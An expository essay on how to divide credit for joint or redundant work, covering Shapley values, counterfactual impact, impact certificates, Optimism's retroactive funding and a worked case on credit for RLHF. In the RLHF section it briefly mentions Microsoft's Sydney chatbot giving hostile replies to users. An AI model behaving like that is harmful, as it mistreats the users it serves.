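In *What We Together Do*, a draft paper, Parfit (1988) argues that this theory is unnecessary and withdraws his earlier view that we need to judge some acts by what a group does together. Bob's choice is part of Alice's circumstances when she asks what she should do, but not when they ask what they should do together. So if both fund P, each may have done the best they could, even though together they could have done better.

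Parfit thinks that in practice each person should predict what the others will do and choose the act with the best expected result. The best outcome often stands out, so people who share a goal can expect one another to aim for it. Even if Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to fund P or R, she should fund Q, because the total then averages 15, compared with 12.5 if she funds P.

The outcome that stands out isn't always the best one. Parfit describes two rescuers who can't communicate and can save people only if they both choose the same one of three options. One option would save nine people, and the other two would save ten each. Both rescuers should choose the option that saves nine, because it is the only one of its kind. If each picked one of the other two at random, they would match only half the time and save five people on average.

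Parfit's approach works when people can predict one another, but it can fail if they have misleading evidence. In his example, a believable joker tells each person that the other will choose the worse option. Regan's first step helps guard against this. Grantmakers can usually call each other before they decide, and a short conversation is better evidence than a guess about what the other will find obvious.

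### A procedure for the next decision

These cases support the following procedure for choosing a grant or a job:

1. List the other people whose choices affect the result, and ask whether each might change their choice in response to yours, now or in later rounds.
2. Treat the choices that won't change as background, even if the people concerned haven't acted yet.
3. Talk to those who might change and who share your goal. Compare the total value of each plan you could carry out together, and agree on the best one.
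4. If you can't reach an agreement with someone, estimate the probability of each choice they might make, including how they would react to yours.
5. Choose the option with the highest expected total. This is the same as choosing by expected counterfactual impact.

The fifth step can lead to an option that we know will not turn out to be the best. In another case from Parfit's draft, ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one gate would save all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing a second gate would do the reverse. Closing a third gate would save nine wherever they are. We should close the third, because either of the others would save only five on average.

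The three teams can agree on a plan without calculating shares. They can see that one or two attempts are better than three, and draw lots to decide who stays out. If a team won't stay out without payment, shares may still help the teams divide the cost.

The best plan also depends on how many people will cooperate. Suppose that twelve of Sempere's twenty people are willing to leave the joint project, while the other eight will stay whatever happens. If the twelve leave, they produce 120 and the other eight produce nothing, which is better than the 100 that all twenty would produce by staying. If only nine were willing to leave, they would produce 90 by leaving, so they should stay.

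## Rewarding contributors after the result is known

Researchers who expect to be rewarded after a result is known may change what they work on next, how hard they work and whom they work with. Prizes are the oldest form of such rewards. Retroactive grants, in which a funder pays for work that has already proved useful, usually cover many projects at once. An impact certificate is a tradable claim on the good that a project did.

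Kuhn, in *Explaining impact purchases*, describes selling half the impact of a blog post about donation matching to Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who had invented the certificates. After the sale, readers were supposed to give Kuhn only half as much credit for the post. *Impact purchase first round results* gives the price as $600, which valued the whole post at $1,200. In the same round, $400 bought 3 percent of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to mark the end of an online novel, which valued all of that work at about $13,300. According to *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015), the scheme had distributed only $5,000 of a planned $10,000 before its last round.

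An investor can buy a certificate from a researcher who has no money yet, then sell it to a foundation if the project succeeds.

### One result, one price

Suppose a result worth 100 needed both group A's dataset and group B's method. If each group sells a certificate for its full counterfactual impact, a foundation that buys both pays 200. On the same basis, it would pay Newton and Leibniz nothing for calculus, because each invented it without the other. A buyer therefore needs shares that add up to the result's total value. Habryka's certificate covered only organising the parties, so anyone who also wanted to buy the hosts' part would have had to decide how much of the parties' value came from organising and how much from hosting.

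Shares that sum to the total value may still not cover each group's costs. Suppose the dataset costs 60 to build and the method costs 20. The project is worth doing because its value of 100 exceeds the total cost of 80, but group A, which builds the dataset, will refuse if it expects a Shapley payment of 50. Subtracting the costs before dividing solves this. The net value is 20, so each group gets its costs plus 10, and the payments are 70 and 30.

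### Paying for redundant work, or paying nothing for it

Suppose two teams can each attempt a result worth 100. Each has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and a second success adds no value. If both succeed, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Rule | If one team succeeds | If both succeed | Average payment to each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 100 to that team | 0 to each | 25 |
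| Shapley value | 100 to that team | 50 to each | 37.5 |
| Prize for finishing first | 100 to that team | 100 to the first | 37.5 |

The second attempt adds only 25 to the expected value. If it costs 30, the Shapley payment still makes it profitable, as it did for the third team in Crisford's example, so the field pays for redundant work. A prize for the winner looks much harsher but has the same fault.

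Counterfactual payment leads to the right decision here on average, but if two teams both succeed, neither is paid. A small laboratory may be unable to take the risk of not being paid, even when its attempt is worth making.

Counterfactual payment does more damage when both teams are sure to succeed. Suppose each attempt costs 30. A team gets 100 if it goes ahead alone, but each gets 0 if both go ahead. If neither can find out what the other will do, both may hold back, and nobody produces the result. Under Shapley payment, each gets 50 and both go ahead, so the field spends 60 on something that one team could have done for 30.

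### The routes an author didn't take

A redundant team still produces a good result, but credit can also lead an author to produce a bad one. In Doron-Arad and Mossel's example, an author writes a poor version alone. Their November 2026 theorem shows how general this problem is.

In their model, a creator can reach a result by several routes, and the result's value may depend on the route. For each route, a coalition's value is how much its members' contributions account for. The creator knows all these values and picks the route that gives her the most credit. The construction behind the theorem has two kinds of route. The creator's own route is worth a small amount, δ, and depends on nobody else. The alternative is worth 1, all of which comes from a colleague's earlier work.

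| | Creator's own route | Colleague's route |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | δ | 1 |
| Value of the creator alone | δ | 0 |
| Value of the colleague alone | 0 | 1 |
| Creator's credit | δ | 0 |
| Colleague's credit | 0 | 1 |

If δ is 0.01, the creator earns 0.01 by taking her own route and nothing by taking the better one. She therefore takes her own route, and 99 percent of the possible value is lost. Since δ can be as small as we like, no positive fraction of the possible value is guaranteed.

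The last two rows hold for any rule that meets three conditions:

- The credit sums to the value of the result on the route actually taken, and nobody's credit is negative.
- Anyone who adds nothing to any coalition on any route gets nothing.
- Credit is *submodular*. Take two sets of coalition values, and form a third from the larger value for each coalition and a fourth from the smaller. A person's credits under the third and fourth must not sum to more than their credits under the original two.

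Submodularity expresses the idea that overlapping contributions shouldn't earn extra credit. It is weaker than additivity, which would make the two sums equal.

The proof is easiest to follow with additivity. We can split the coalition values into two games, one with only the route taken and the other with only the routes not taken. In the second game, the actual result is worth nothing, so the credits sum to zero, and because none can be negative, everyone gets zero. Adding the games together leaves each person with their credit from the first game, so the unused routes have no effect. With submodularity, the same steps show only that nobody's credit in the full game exceeds their credit in the first. But the credits sum to the same total in both games, so each person's credit must be the same in both.

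If the rule ignores unused routes, the creator's credit can't depend on whether she passed over a better one. The rule also can't reward her for choosing the colleague's route, because she adds nothing there. The theorem doesn't assume symmetry, so it also covers rules that credit people in order of arrival. If we require symmetry and full additivity as well, the only rule left is the Shapley value for the route taken.

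The incentive favors the creator's own route just as strongly when both routes are worth 1, because she gets 1 for her own and 0 for the colleague's. A software engineer paid by such a rule would write a feature from scratch instead of using a free library that does the same job.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves only that some cases go wrong. It also takes the coalition values as given, and Doron-Arad and Mossel note that an evaluator may still use counterfactuals to set them. This matters for the example, which values the colleague's work at the full 1 without the creator. If nobody else would have turned that work into the finished result, both people are necessary, and the Shapley value gives each 0.5. The creator then prefers the better route unless her own version is worth more than 0.5. If it is worth 0.6, she will still write the worse version, but the loss is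 at most 0.4 instead of nearly everything.

Without submodularity, and additivity with it, a rule can ensure that the creator always earns most by taking the best route, provided she could add something on at least one route. Doron-Arad and Mossel's rule divides the value of the result equally among everyone who could have added something on any route. The creator gets half of whatever she produces, so she earns 0.005 from her own route and 0.5 from the colleague's. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to citations, which acknowledge relevant earlier work without giving it a weight.

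The rule has drawbacks as a way to pay people. For Euler's sum of inverse squares, it would give Euler, Newton and Pythagoras a third each, although Euler didn't use Pythagoras's theorem. Someone who could have made a trivial improvement would get as much as the main author, which would encourage people to prepare small contributions that nobody needs. Other rules meet the same conditions. One of them gives more to people who could have produced more alone, but it also pays people for approaches nobody used.

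### Which problem to work on

Credit also affects which problems researchers choose. In Kleinberg and Oren (2011), *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, each researcher picks one problem, and each problem has an importance and a chance that a given researcher will solve it. In the basic version, everyone who solves a problem splits the credit equally, and the total credit equals the problem's importance. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, point out that this equal split is a case of the Shapley value.

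Suppose two equally able researchers can each choose between an easy problem worth 90, which either is certain to solve, and a hard one worth 200, which each has a 20 percent chance of solving. If both choose the easy problem, each gets 45. A researcher who switched to the hard problem would get 40 on average, so both stay and the total is 90. If one switched, the expected total would be 90 + 40 = 130.

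A community can fix this in two ways that look unfair:

- It can overpay for the hard problem. Any reward above 225 brings more than 45 on average, so one researcher switches.
- It can favour one researcher. If the more famous of the two gets 60 of the 90 when both solve the easy problem, the other gets only 30 and does better on the hard one.

Kleinberg and Oren prove that giving credit out of proportion to a problem's importance or to individual contributions can lead self-interested researchers to the best overall choice of problems. One advantage of favouring famous researchers is that a funder's payments still sum to the value of the results. When the researchers are equally able, dividing credit by weights that differ steeply enough makes every equilibrium optimal. Each researcher then gets approximately what they add to the work of those ranked above them, as in the rule that always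 adds players in one fixed order. This result requires equally able researchers, so it is consistent with Marden and Wierman's theorem that no division of the total works in every situation.

It doesn't follow that famous scientists actually receive the right amount of extra credit. To set the right amount, somebody would have to know how important and difficult every problem is.

In this model, equal splitting also guarantees that the value at any equilibrium is at least half of the best possible. Paying every successful researcher for the whole result gives no such guarantee. In an example adapted from Carmon and colleagues, ten researchers can each solve any one of ten problems with certainty. One problem is worth 101 and the others are worth 100 each. If everyone who solves a problem gets full credit, all ten choose the one worth 101. A funder would then pay 1,010 for a result worth 101,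 while the ten could have produced 1,001 by working on different problems. If they split the credit equally, two people on the same problem would get about 50 each, so each chooses a different problem.

Carmon and colleagues doubt that real credit is split evenly, since two groups who publish close together don't each lose half the benefit. They also consider the distress of seeing someone else solve your problem, which acts as a penalty. In the two-researcher example, a penalty slightly above 5 is enough to move one of them to the hard problem. They prove that, for equally able researchers, a suitable penalty guarantees at least two thirds of the best possible value, instead of half.

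### How hard people work in a team

When researchers work together, the community usually can't see who did what. *Credit attribution and collaborative work* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2021) assumes that the community infers each member's effort from what it knows about their abilities, and gives credit in proportion to that effort. In the model, more effort makes a breakthrough more likely at any moment, and more able members find the same effort easier.

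Rewarding contributors after the result is known can reverse the usual link between ability and credit. Ozerturk and Yildirim's 2019 draft gives an example with three people whose abilities differ by about 3 percent from highest to lowest. On an "easy" project, where the burden of extra effort doesn't rise too steeply, the most able person gets 28 percent of the credit and the least able gets 38 percent. If the most able person expected the most credit, she would work so much harder that her share of the credit would fall short of her share of the effort. The community's beliefs would then be wrong, so the only consistent outcome in which everyone works is one where she works less. On "difficult" projects, where the burden rises steeply, the most able person works most and gets the most credit.

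The draft also calculates the credit that would produce the best level of effort, and finds that every member needs more than full credit for the team's success. The formula is:

Credit needed = 1 + (teammates' combined cost of effort per year ÷ annual discount rate)

The first term, 1, makes each person count the full value of success, and the second makes them count the effort their teammates save when success comes earlier. Suppose two equally able people work on a result whose value falls by 10 percent for each year of delay, and that working at a yearly breakthrough rate of x takes effort worth x²/2 of that value a year. With half the credit each, they each work at a rate of 0.15. The best rate is 0.27 each, which requires promising each of them about 136 percent of the credit.

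A buyer with one payment to divide can't promise more than 100 percent of it. When team members share exactly the total, each receives only part of what their effort adds, which weakens their incentive to work even if the shares are fair. When people instead race each other alone, the draft concludes that full credit for the winner is too much, because the race already makes them work too hard.

*Who gets the credit* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2025) adds spillovers, the boost that one member's effort gives to the other's work. In the 2024 draft, *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork*, each of two members gets credit for their own effort plus the boost they receive. If shares could be fixed in advance, the best ones would be proportional to ability, so a member twice as able as the other would get 67 percent. The table shows what she would get if the community assigned credit afterwards.

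| Boost from a teammate's effort | Abler member's credit | Best credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 67% |
| 29% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 55% | 67% |

The abler member gets too much credit and works too hard when spillovers are low, and gets too little credit and works too little when they are high. An organisation that can't fix each member's share before the work starts may therefore prefer its staff to share less information than they could. Fixing the shares in advance removes this reason for secrecy and makes full information sharing the best policy in the model.

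Credit can also distort the choice of partner. In one of the draft's examples, the owner of a project picks a partner with a third of the ability of the best one available. This lowers the chance of success from 23 percent to 12 percent but raises the owner's expected share of the credit from 22 percent to 70 percent.

### How Optimism has divided its rewards

The largest experiments with retroactive payment are in cryptocurrency. Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, rewards projects that have already benefited its users and developers. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism’s Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme as a large-scale experiment in decentralised governance. Optimism lists a first round of $1 million in November 2022, followed by 10 million of its OP tokens in May 2023 and 30 million that October.

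The fourth round divided 10 million OP among 230 projects, according to Carl Cervone of Open Source Observer. The average was about 43,000 OP, but Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports a median of 13,000, down from 45,000 in the round before. The top 20 percent of applicants received about 70 percent of the tokens. This distribution is closer to how a market pays than to an equal split, and it gives projects more reason to aim for a large success.

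The programme divided a fixed pot, but counted only applicants as players. The rewarded projects accounted for about 20 percent of the activity on Optimism's group of networks. In a survey of recipients, 41 percent said they had missed earlier rounds because they didn't know the programme rewarded projects like theirs, so the prospect of a reward can't have encouraged their work at the time.

In 2025 Optimism moved to monthly payments under a formula. Open Source Observer describes the three versions that voters chose between. One favoured high current use, another favoured growth, and the winner, called Goldilocks, emphasised retention. Retention is the lower of a project's figures for the current and previous periods. A project that jumps from 100 users to 300 scores 100, while one that had 300 in both periods scores 300. The formula therefore gives developers less reason to buy a month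 of traffic just before a payment. By July, after five of six monthly periods, Optimism had awarded 6.6 million OP (Optimism, 2025).

None of these figures is a marginal contribution. If two exchanges offer the same service and each has half the users, a formula based on use pays both, although the users of either could switch to the other. The Shapley value has the same fault of paying for redundant work. Use is also a poor guide to how much of a project would have existed without the reward. Optimism still lists whether the payments shift developers' attention among the things it wants to measure. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reports that Ethereum's various funding schemes have distributed more than $150 million, and includes measuring outcomes among the problems they have yet to solve.

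## A worked case: credit for an alignment method that others would have found later

A fund that wanted to reward the people behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would first have to find out whether they had done more good than harm. RLHF trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People choose the better of two outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers worried about AI safety did much of the early work. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, and critics think this sped up AI development dangerously.

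### Who developed RLHF and who paid for it

Most later work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Paul Christiano, the co-inventor of impact certificates, and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and three of their four coauthors worked at DeepMind. The team taught AI agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the games' scores, using human feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

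OpenAI acknowledged that others had explored human feedback before, and described its contribution as making the approach work on much more complicated tasks. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names one predecessor, TAMER, in which people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and a reward model learned from the scores. However, the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* include the question of whether Christiano regrets "inventing RLHF", which suggests that he was its only inventor.

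Applying the method to language models took several more years and more people. Christiano (2023) recounts in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that in 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Ryan Lowe later led the effort to put the results into production. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, in 2022, and used the same methods for ChatGPT that November. Lambert lists Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia among the other companies that have used RLHF on language models.

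Open Philanthropy (2017) has a possible claim to credit because it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI three months before the first paper appeared. The money was for general support over three years, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which included a seat on OpenAI's board. It also noted that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue. The 2017 paper would therefore probably have appeared without the grant. The grant's effect on the language-model work of 2018 and 2019 is harder to judge, because the grant was paying part of OpenAI's costs by then and nobody has published an estimate of what OpenAI would have cut without it.

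### Christiano's estimate of his own impact

Christiano published his assessment in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same ingredients as RLHF, so somebody had to get it working first.

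The main downside Christiano considered was that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, which speeds up progress towards dangerous ones. He thought this effect was small. In his view, imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

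A commenter argued that the work on RLHF did neither good nor harm if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that this is the main kind of effect most science has. He is right, but his point also limits replaceability as a defence. If others would have found the method two years later, the work is responsible for two years of both the benefit and the harm. Replaceability makes the net effect smaller, but it can't turn a harmful contribution into a good one unless the work brought the benefits and the harms forward by different amounts.

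### The critics, and effects that add up to too much

The main critic in the comments attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. The critic also doubted that anyone else was about to do the same. Apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF process.

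Christiano thought that ChatGPT had surprised people mainly because it was easy to use and because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also objected to the critic's way of assigning effects. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers, and if each of these were assigned a similarly large effect, the effects would add up to "much more than the actual variance at stake".

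Another commenter replied with the example of two co-founders who would not have started their company without each other. Their counterfactual impacts sum to twice the company's impact, as in the dataset example. So the $10 billion figure could be right, as long as nobody adds it to similar figures for Google and Microsoft.

Christiano later conceded part of this and improved his test. When many independent factors push investment up or down, the squares of their effects should add up to the total variance, but the effects themselves needn't add up to any particular total. Suppose investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent factors could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100², even though their effects sum to $1,000 billion. The critic defined AI investment broadly, putting the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. On that definition, $10 billion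 is an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano said he would probably agree with.

They then compared estimates in units of time, which showed how far apart they were. Christiano thought that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, with at least half of ChatGPT's effect attributed to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks.

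Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a different criticism. He calls RLHF crucial to ChatGPT's launch, which helped start "a furious race" to build superhuman AI. He thinks this pattern will recur, because alignment methods make AI systems acceptable to customers and governments and so attract money. He expects the resulting systems to be dangerous even if people keep control of them, since they will make it easier to develop weapons such as engineered viruses. He argues that each year of having RLHF earlier may have a negative value, but he doesn't estimate how much sooner anything happened because of it.

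### What later evidence shows about the dispute

Christiano's claim about imitation learning now looks too strong. Lambert says that for a time after ChatGPT's release, many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and a common view was that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment". Instruction tuning is a form of imitation learning. The companies that adopted RLHF early did better, and later research has repeatedly found that it is hard to build a competitive model without RLHF and related methods. Lambert has built RLHF systems for years and may be inclined to rate them highly, but several competing companies still use these methods, which supports his view.

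This doesn't settle how ChatGPT would have fared without RLHF in 2022. Christiano had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, in which the one with RLHF was only modestly better. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. The critic believed it had been trained without RLHF. Someone replied that poor training by Microsoft was to blame instead, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. Sydney is weak evidence because it is only one chatbot and people were partly guessing about how it was trained. But comparisons on ordinary tasks are also a poor guide to how a model behaves when users try to provoke it, which would matter to a company worried about its reputation.

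Given the doubts that Lambert describes, if companies hesitated even after ChatGPT, many would presumably have taken longer to develop the method without its example. But A's counterfactual impact depends only on the quickest alternative. DeepMind and Anthropic were both using RLHF on language models in 2022, which suggests a short gap. Neither was an independent rival, though, because DeepMind researchers had coauthored the 2017 paper and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If we remove only Christiano, DeepMind's researchers might have continued the work. If we remove the whole collaboration, we have to estimate how long people outside it would have taken. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), argued that safety research should be open so that good practices spread widely. Spreading a method through publication makes its later use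 weaker evidence of who else would have invented it.

RLHF may also have had effects that outlast any head start. Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, solves the same mathematical problem without a separate reward model. Since late 2024 much of the innovation has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores an answer by checking it, for example by running a program's tests. Lambert expects people to see RLHF as the step that led companies to invest in reinforcement learning for large models. If that is right, the critics have underestimated RLHF's effect on capabilities by concentrating on ChatGPT. But without RLHF, companies might have gone straight to verifiable rewards, which need no human preferences.

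So the later evidence supports the critics' view of how useful RLHF was, but doesn't reliably show when someone else would have developed it. A simplified example with known dates shows which parts of the dispute depend on that timing.

### Two groups and a baseline date

Suppose group A publishes an alignment method now, and each year of having it sooner is worth 10. Group B, working independently, would have published an equally good method in year 2. If neither group existed, AI systems that do research would have found it in year 3. Year 3 is the baseline date because the AI systems aren't counted as players.

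A's counterfactual impact under the speed-up formula is 2 × 10 = 20, because without A, B would have found the method later. B's counterfactual impact is 0, because A has already published.

To calculate the Shapley values, we measure each coalition against the baseline date. A alone brings the method forward by three years, so v(A) = 30. B alone brings it forward by one year, so v(B) = 10. Together they do no better than A alone, so v(AB) = 30. A adds 30 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. B adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.

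The table repeats the calculation for two other baseline dates.

| Baseline date | A's counterfactual impact | B's counterfactual impact | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value | Joint impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Year 3 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Year 10 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A's counterfactual impact stays at 20 because it compares the actual world with one where only A is missing. In that world, B publishes in year 2, so it makes no difference when the AI systems would have succeeded.

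The Shapley values also use a comparison in which both groups are missing, because whoever joins first joins an empty coalition. The world then waits until the baseline date. We can see the effect by dividing up the time. Only A could have supplied the method during the first two years, so A gets all 20 for them. Either group could have supplied it from year 2 until the baseline date, so they split the value of that period equally. If the baseline date is year T, the shares are:

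A = 20 + 10(T − 2)/2

B = 10(T − 2)/2

Each extra year before the baseline date therefore adds 5 to both shares. A always gets 20 more than B, but B's proportion of the total rises from zero at year 2 to 40 percent at year 10.

A's counterfactual impact depends on the AI systems if they would have succeeded before B, or if B didn't exist. For example, with a baseline date of year 1, removing A delays the method by only one year, so A's impact is 10. In general, a contributor's counterfactual impact covers the time until a rival group or the AI systems would have found the method, whichever is earlier.

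Christiano was certain that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later, but this affects his counterfactual impact only if the baseline date is early. His disagreement with the critic about who else would have done it matters more. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued that RLHF would speed up commercial development. They disagreed, then, about whether B existed and when it would have published.

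### Adding a funder

Now suppose A could not have worked without a funder, F, while B had its own money. The baseline date is still year 3. A coalition is worth 30 if it contains both F and A, 10 if it contains B but not both F and A, and 0 otherwise.

The three can join in six possible orders. A adds something only in the three orders where F joins before it. In one of these, B hasn't joined yet and A adds 30. In the other two, B has already joined and A adds 20. A's average is therefore (30 + 20 + 20)/6 = 11.67, and the funder's is the same by symmetry. B adds 10 in the four orders where F and A haven't both joined before it, so its average is 6.67.

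| | Funder | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 11.67 | 11.67 | 6.67 | 30 |

F and A each have the same counterfactual impact that A had before, because if either is missing, the method arrives in year 2. The joint impact of all three is still 30, but their counterfactual impacts now sum to 40.

B's share has risen from 5 to 6.67, although B has done nothing more. B now joins before the rival team is complete in a larger share of the orderings, because that team needs two members. As when funders split, the shares depend on how many players we list.

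This effect grows as the baseline date gets later. At year 10, the funder and A get 23.33 each and B gets 53.33. B's share exceeds A's whenever the baseline date is later than year 4. These shares may be a reasonable measure of how many ways the world had of getting the method, since B could have supplied it alone and neither of the others could. But they would be a strange way to divide a prize, because A's paper came out two years sooner and B's didn't change when anyone got the method.

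If the same funder also supports B, and B couldn't work without it, the funder's counterfactual impact rises from 20 to 30, because removing the funder now removes both groups and the world has to wait for the AI systems. With a baseline date of year 10 instead of year 3, its counterfactual impact would be 100. With the year 3 baseline, the Shapley values are 16.67 for the funder, 11.67 for A and 1.67 for B. A funder that supports most of a field therefore has to consider what would have happened without any of its grantees.

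### If each year does harm

If Nielsen is right, having the method earlier may make the world worse. If each year of earlier availability has a value of −10, every figure keeps its size but changes sign.

| Value of each year | Measure | Funder | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | Counterfactual impact | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| +10 | Shapley value | 11.67 | 11.67 | 6.67 | 30 |
| −10 | Counterfactual impact | −20 | −20 | 0 | −40 |
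| −10 | Shapley value | −11.67 | −11.67 | −6.67 | −30 |

Without the funder on the list, the Shapley values are −25 for A and −5 for B.

A can prevent 20 units of harm by not publishing, if B goes ahead in year 2 anyway. Once A has published, B can't prevent any harm by stopping. If A and B agree not to publish, they prevent 30 units, or 100 if the baseline date is year 10. The baseline date doesn't affect A's decision to hold back alone, but it determines how much an agreement would be worth. If AI systems would find the method within a year of B, an agreement adds only 10 units to what A can prevent alone.

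B's counterfactual impact is 0 once A's decision is settled, so B might say that its work is harmless. But if A is holding back and asks B to do the same, B's decision makes a difference of 10 with the original baseline date and 80 if that date is year 10.

In the RLHF dispute, the method had both good and bad effects, and its early discovery may have brought them forward by different numbers of years. Suppose safety researchers gain 14 units of benefit for each year sooner that they have the method, and each year sooner that commercial development happens does 24 units of harm.

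| How much sooner | Benefit | Harm | Net impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers 2 years, companies 2 years | 28 | 48 | −20 |
| Researchers 2 years, companies 3 months | 28 | 6 | 22 |

Christiano's defence corresponds to the second row. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and he thought companies would have adopted it at about the same time without him. The critics think the work brought adoption forward by much more. So the two sides could agree on the value of each year to researchers and companies and still disagree about whether the work was good.

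The benefit may also be too high in both rows. Christiano said the most convincing argument against the work's impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other approaches in the meantime. If the first of the two years was worth nothing to them, the benefit in the table falls to 14, and the net impact in the second row falls from 22 to 8.

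### Applying the discount for AI help consistently

The AI systems in the example find the method in year 3 if nobody else does. Evaluators who expect such help should reduce their estimates of what human researchers add. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, DiGiovanni objects that they do so selectively. The post responds to a common claim that research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, makes much less counterfactual difference than alignment research. Proponents of this claim argue that if alignment succeeds, aligned AI systems can do the s-risk research, and if it fails, there is little hope of influencing the future.

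DiGiovanni answers that people also plan to delegate alignment research to AI systems. This is the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's, and it covers what may be the hardest parts of the work. Anyone who discounts s-risk research because AI systems could do it later should therefore discount alignment research too.

Suppose an alignment project and an s-risk project are each worth 10 for every year sooner they finish. Without the current teams, other people would complete the alignment project in year 8 and the s-risk project in year 12. AI systems could do either one in year 3.

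| Where the evaluator allows for AI help | Alignment project | S-risk project |
|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 80 | 120 |
| S-risk project only | 80 | 30 |
| Both projects | 30 | 30 |

The middle row makes alignment look far better, but only because it uses two different assumptions about the same AI systems.

The discount needn't be equal in every case. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that trustworthy AI systems will be available in year 3, and that if they aren't, other people will have to do the alignment project in year 8. The alignment project is then worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50. If s-risk research is useless whenever trustworthy AI doesn't arrive, the s-risk project is worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18. If it is still useful in that case, it is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 120 = 66. The comparison depends on whether s-risk research can help when alignment goes badly, and both projects get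 the same discount for AI help.

People also have to do some alignment work before they can delegate research to AI systems. If nobody can trust AI systems with research until someone finds a way to check their work, those systems can't replace the people who find that way. Automated researchers have so far done best on problems that a benchmark can measure, so credit for improving a benchmark score should probably be discounted more than credit for learning to supervise vague or open-ended research.

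DiGiovanni concedes that alignment research is probably still more likely to change the chance of misalignment than s-risk research is to change the chance of an s-risk, but thinks people overstate the gap. One person who replied already discounts alignment research for this reason, so not everyone is inconsistent in this way.

An evaluator should also avoid discounting twice. In the example with A and B, expected AI help in year 3 does not reduce A's counterfactual impact, because B would have published a year before that. Subtracting one amount for B and another for the AI systems would understate A's impact.

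If the AI systems' developer wants credit as a player, we have to move the baseline to the date when the method would have arrived without A, B or the AI systems. Suppose that is year 10 and we leave out the funder. A gets 20 for the first two years, A and B split the 10 for the third year, and all three split the remaining 70. The shares are 48.3 for A, 28.3 for B and 23.3 for the developer, which sum to 100 before rounding. B and the developer each have a counterfactual impact of 0, and A's is still 20.

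### What to read from the table

A funder deciding whether to support A should use the counterfactual impact of 20. If the grant costs the equivalent of 15, it is worth making, even though the funder's Shapley value of 11.67 is less than the cost. The figure of 20 is correct only if nobody else would have paid. If another funder would have funded A six months later, the grant brings A's paper forward by half a year, which is worth 5, plus the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. When the funder later reports the result alongside A and B, it can give the joint impact of 30 and its share of 11.67.

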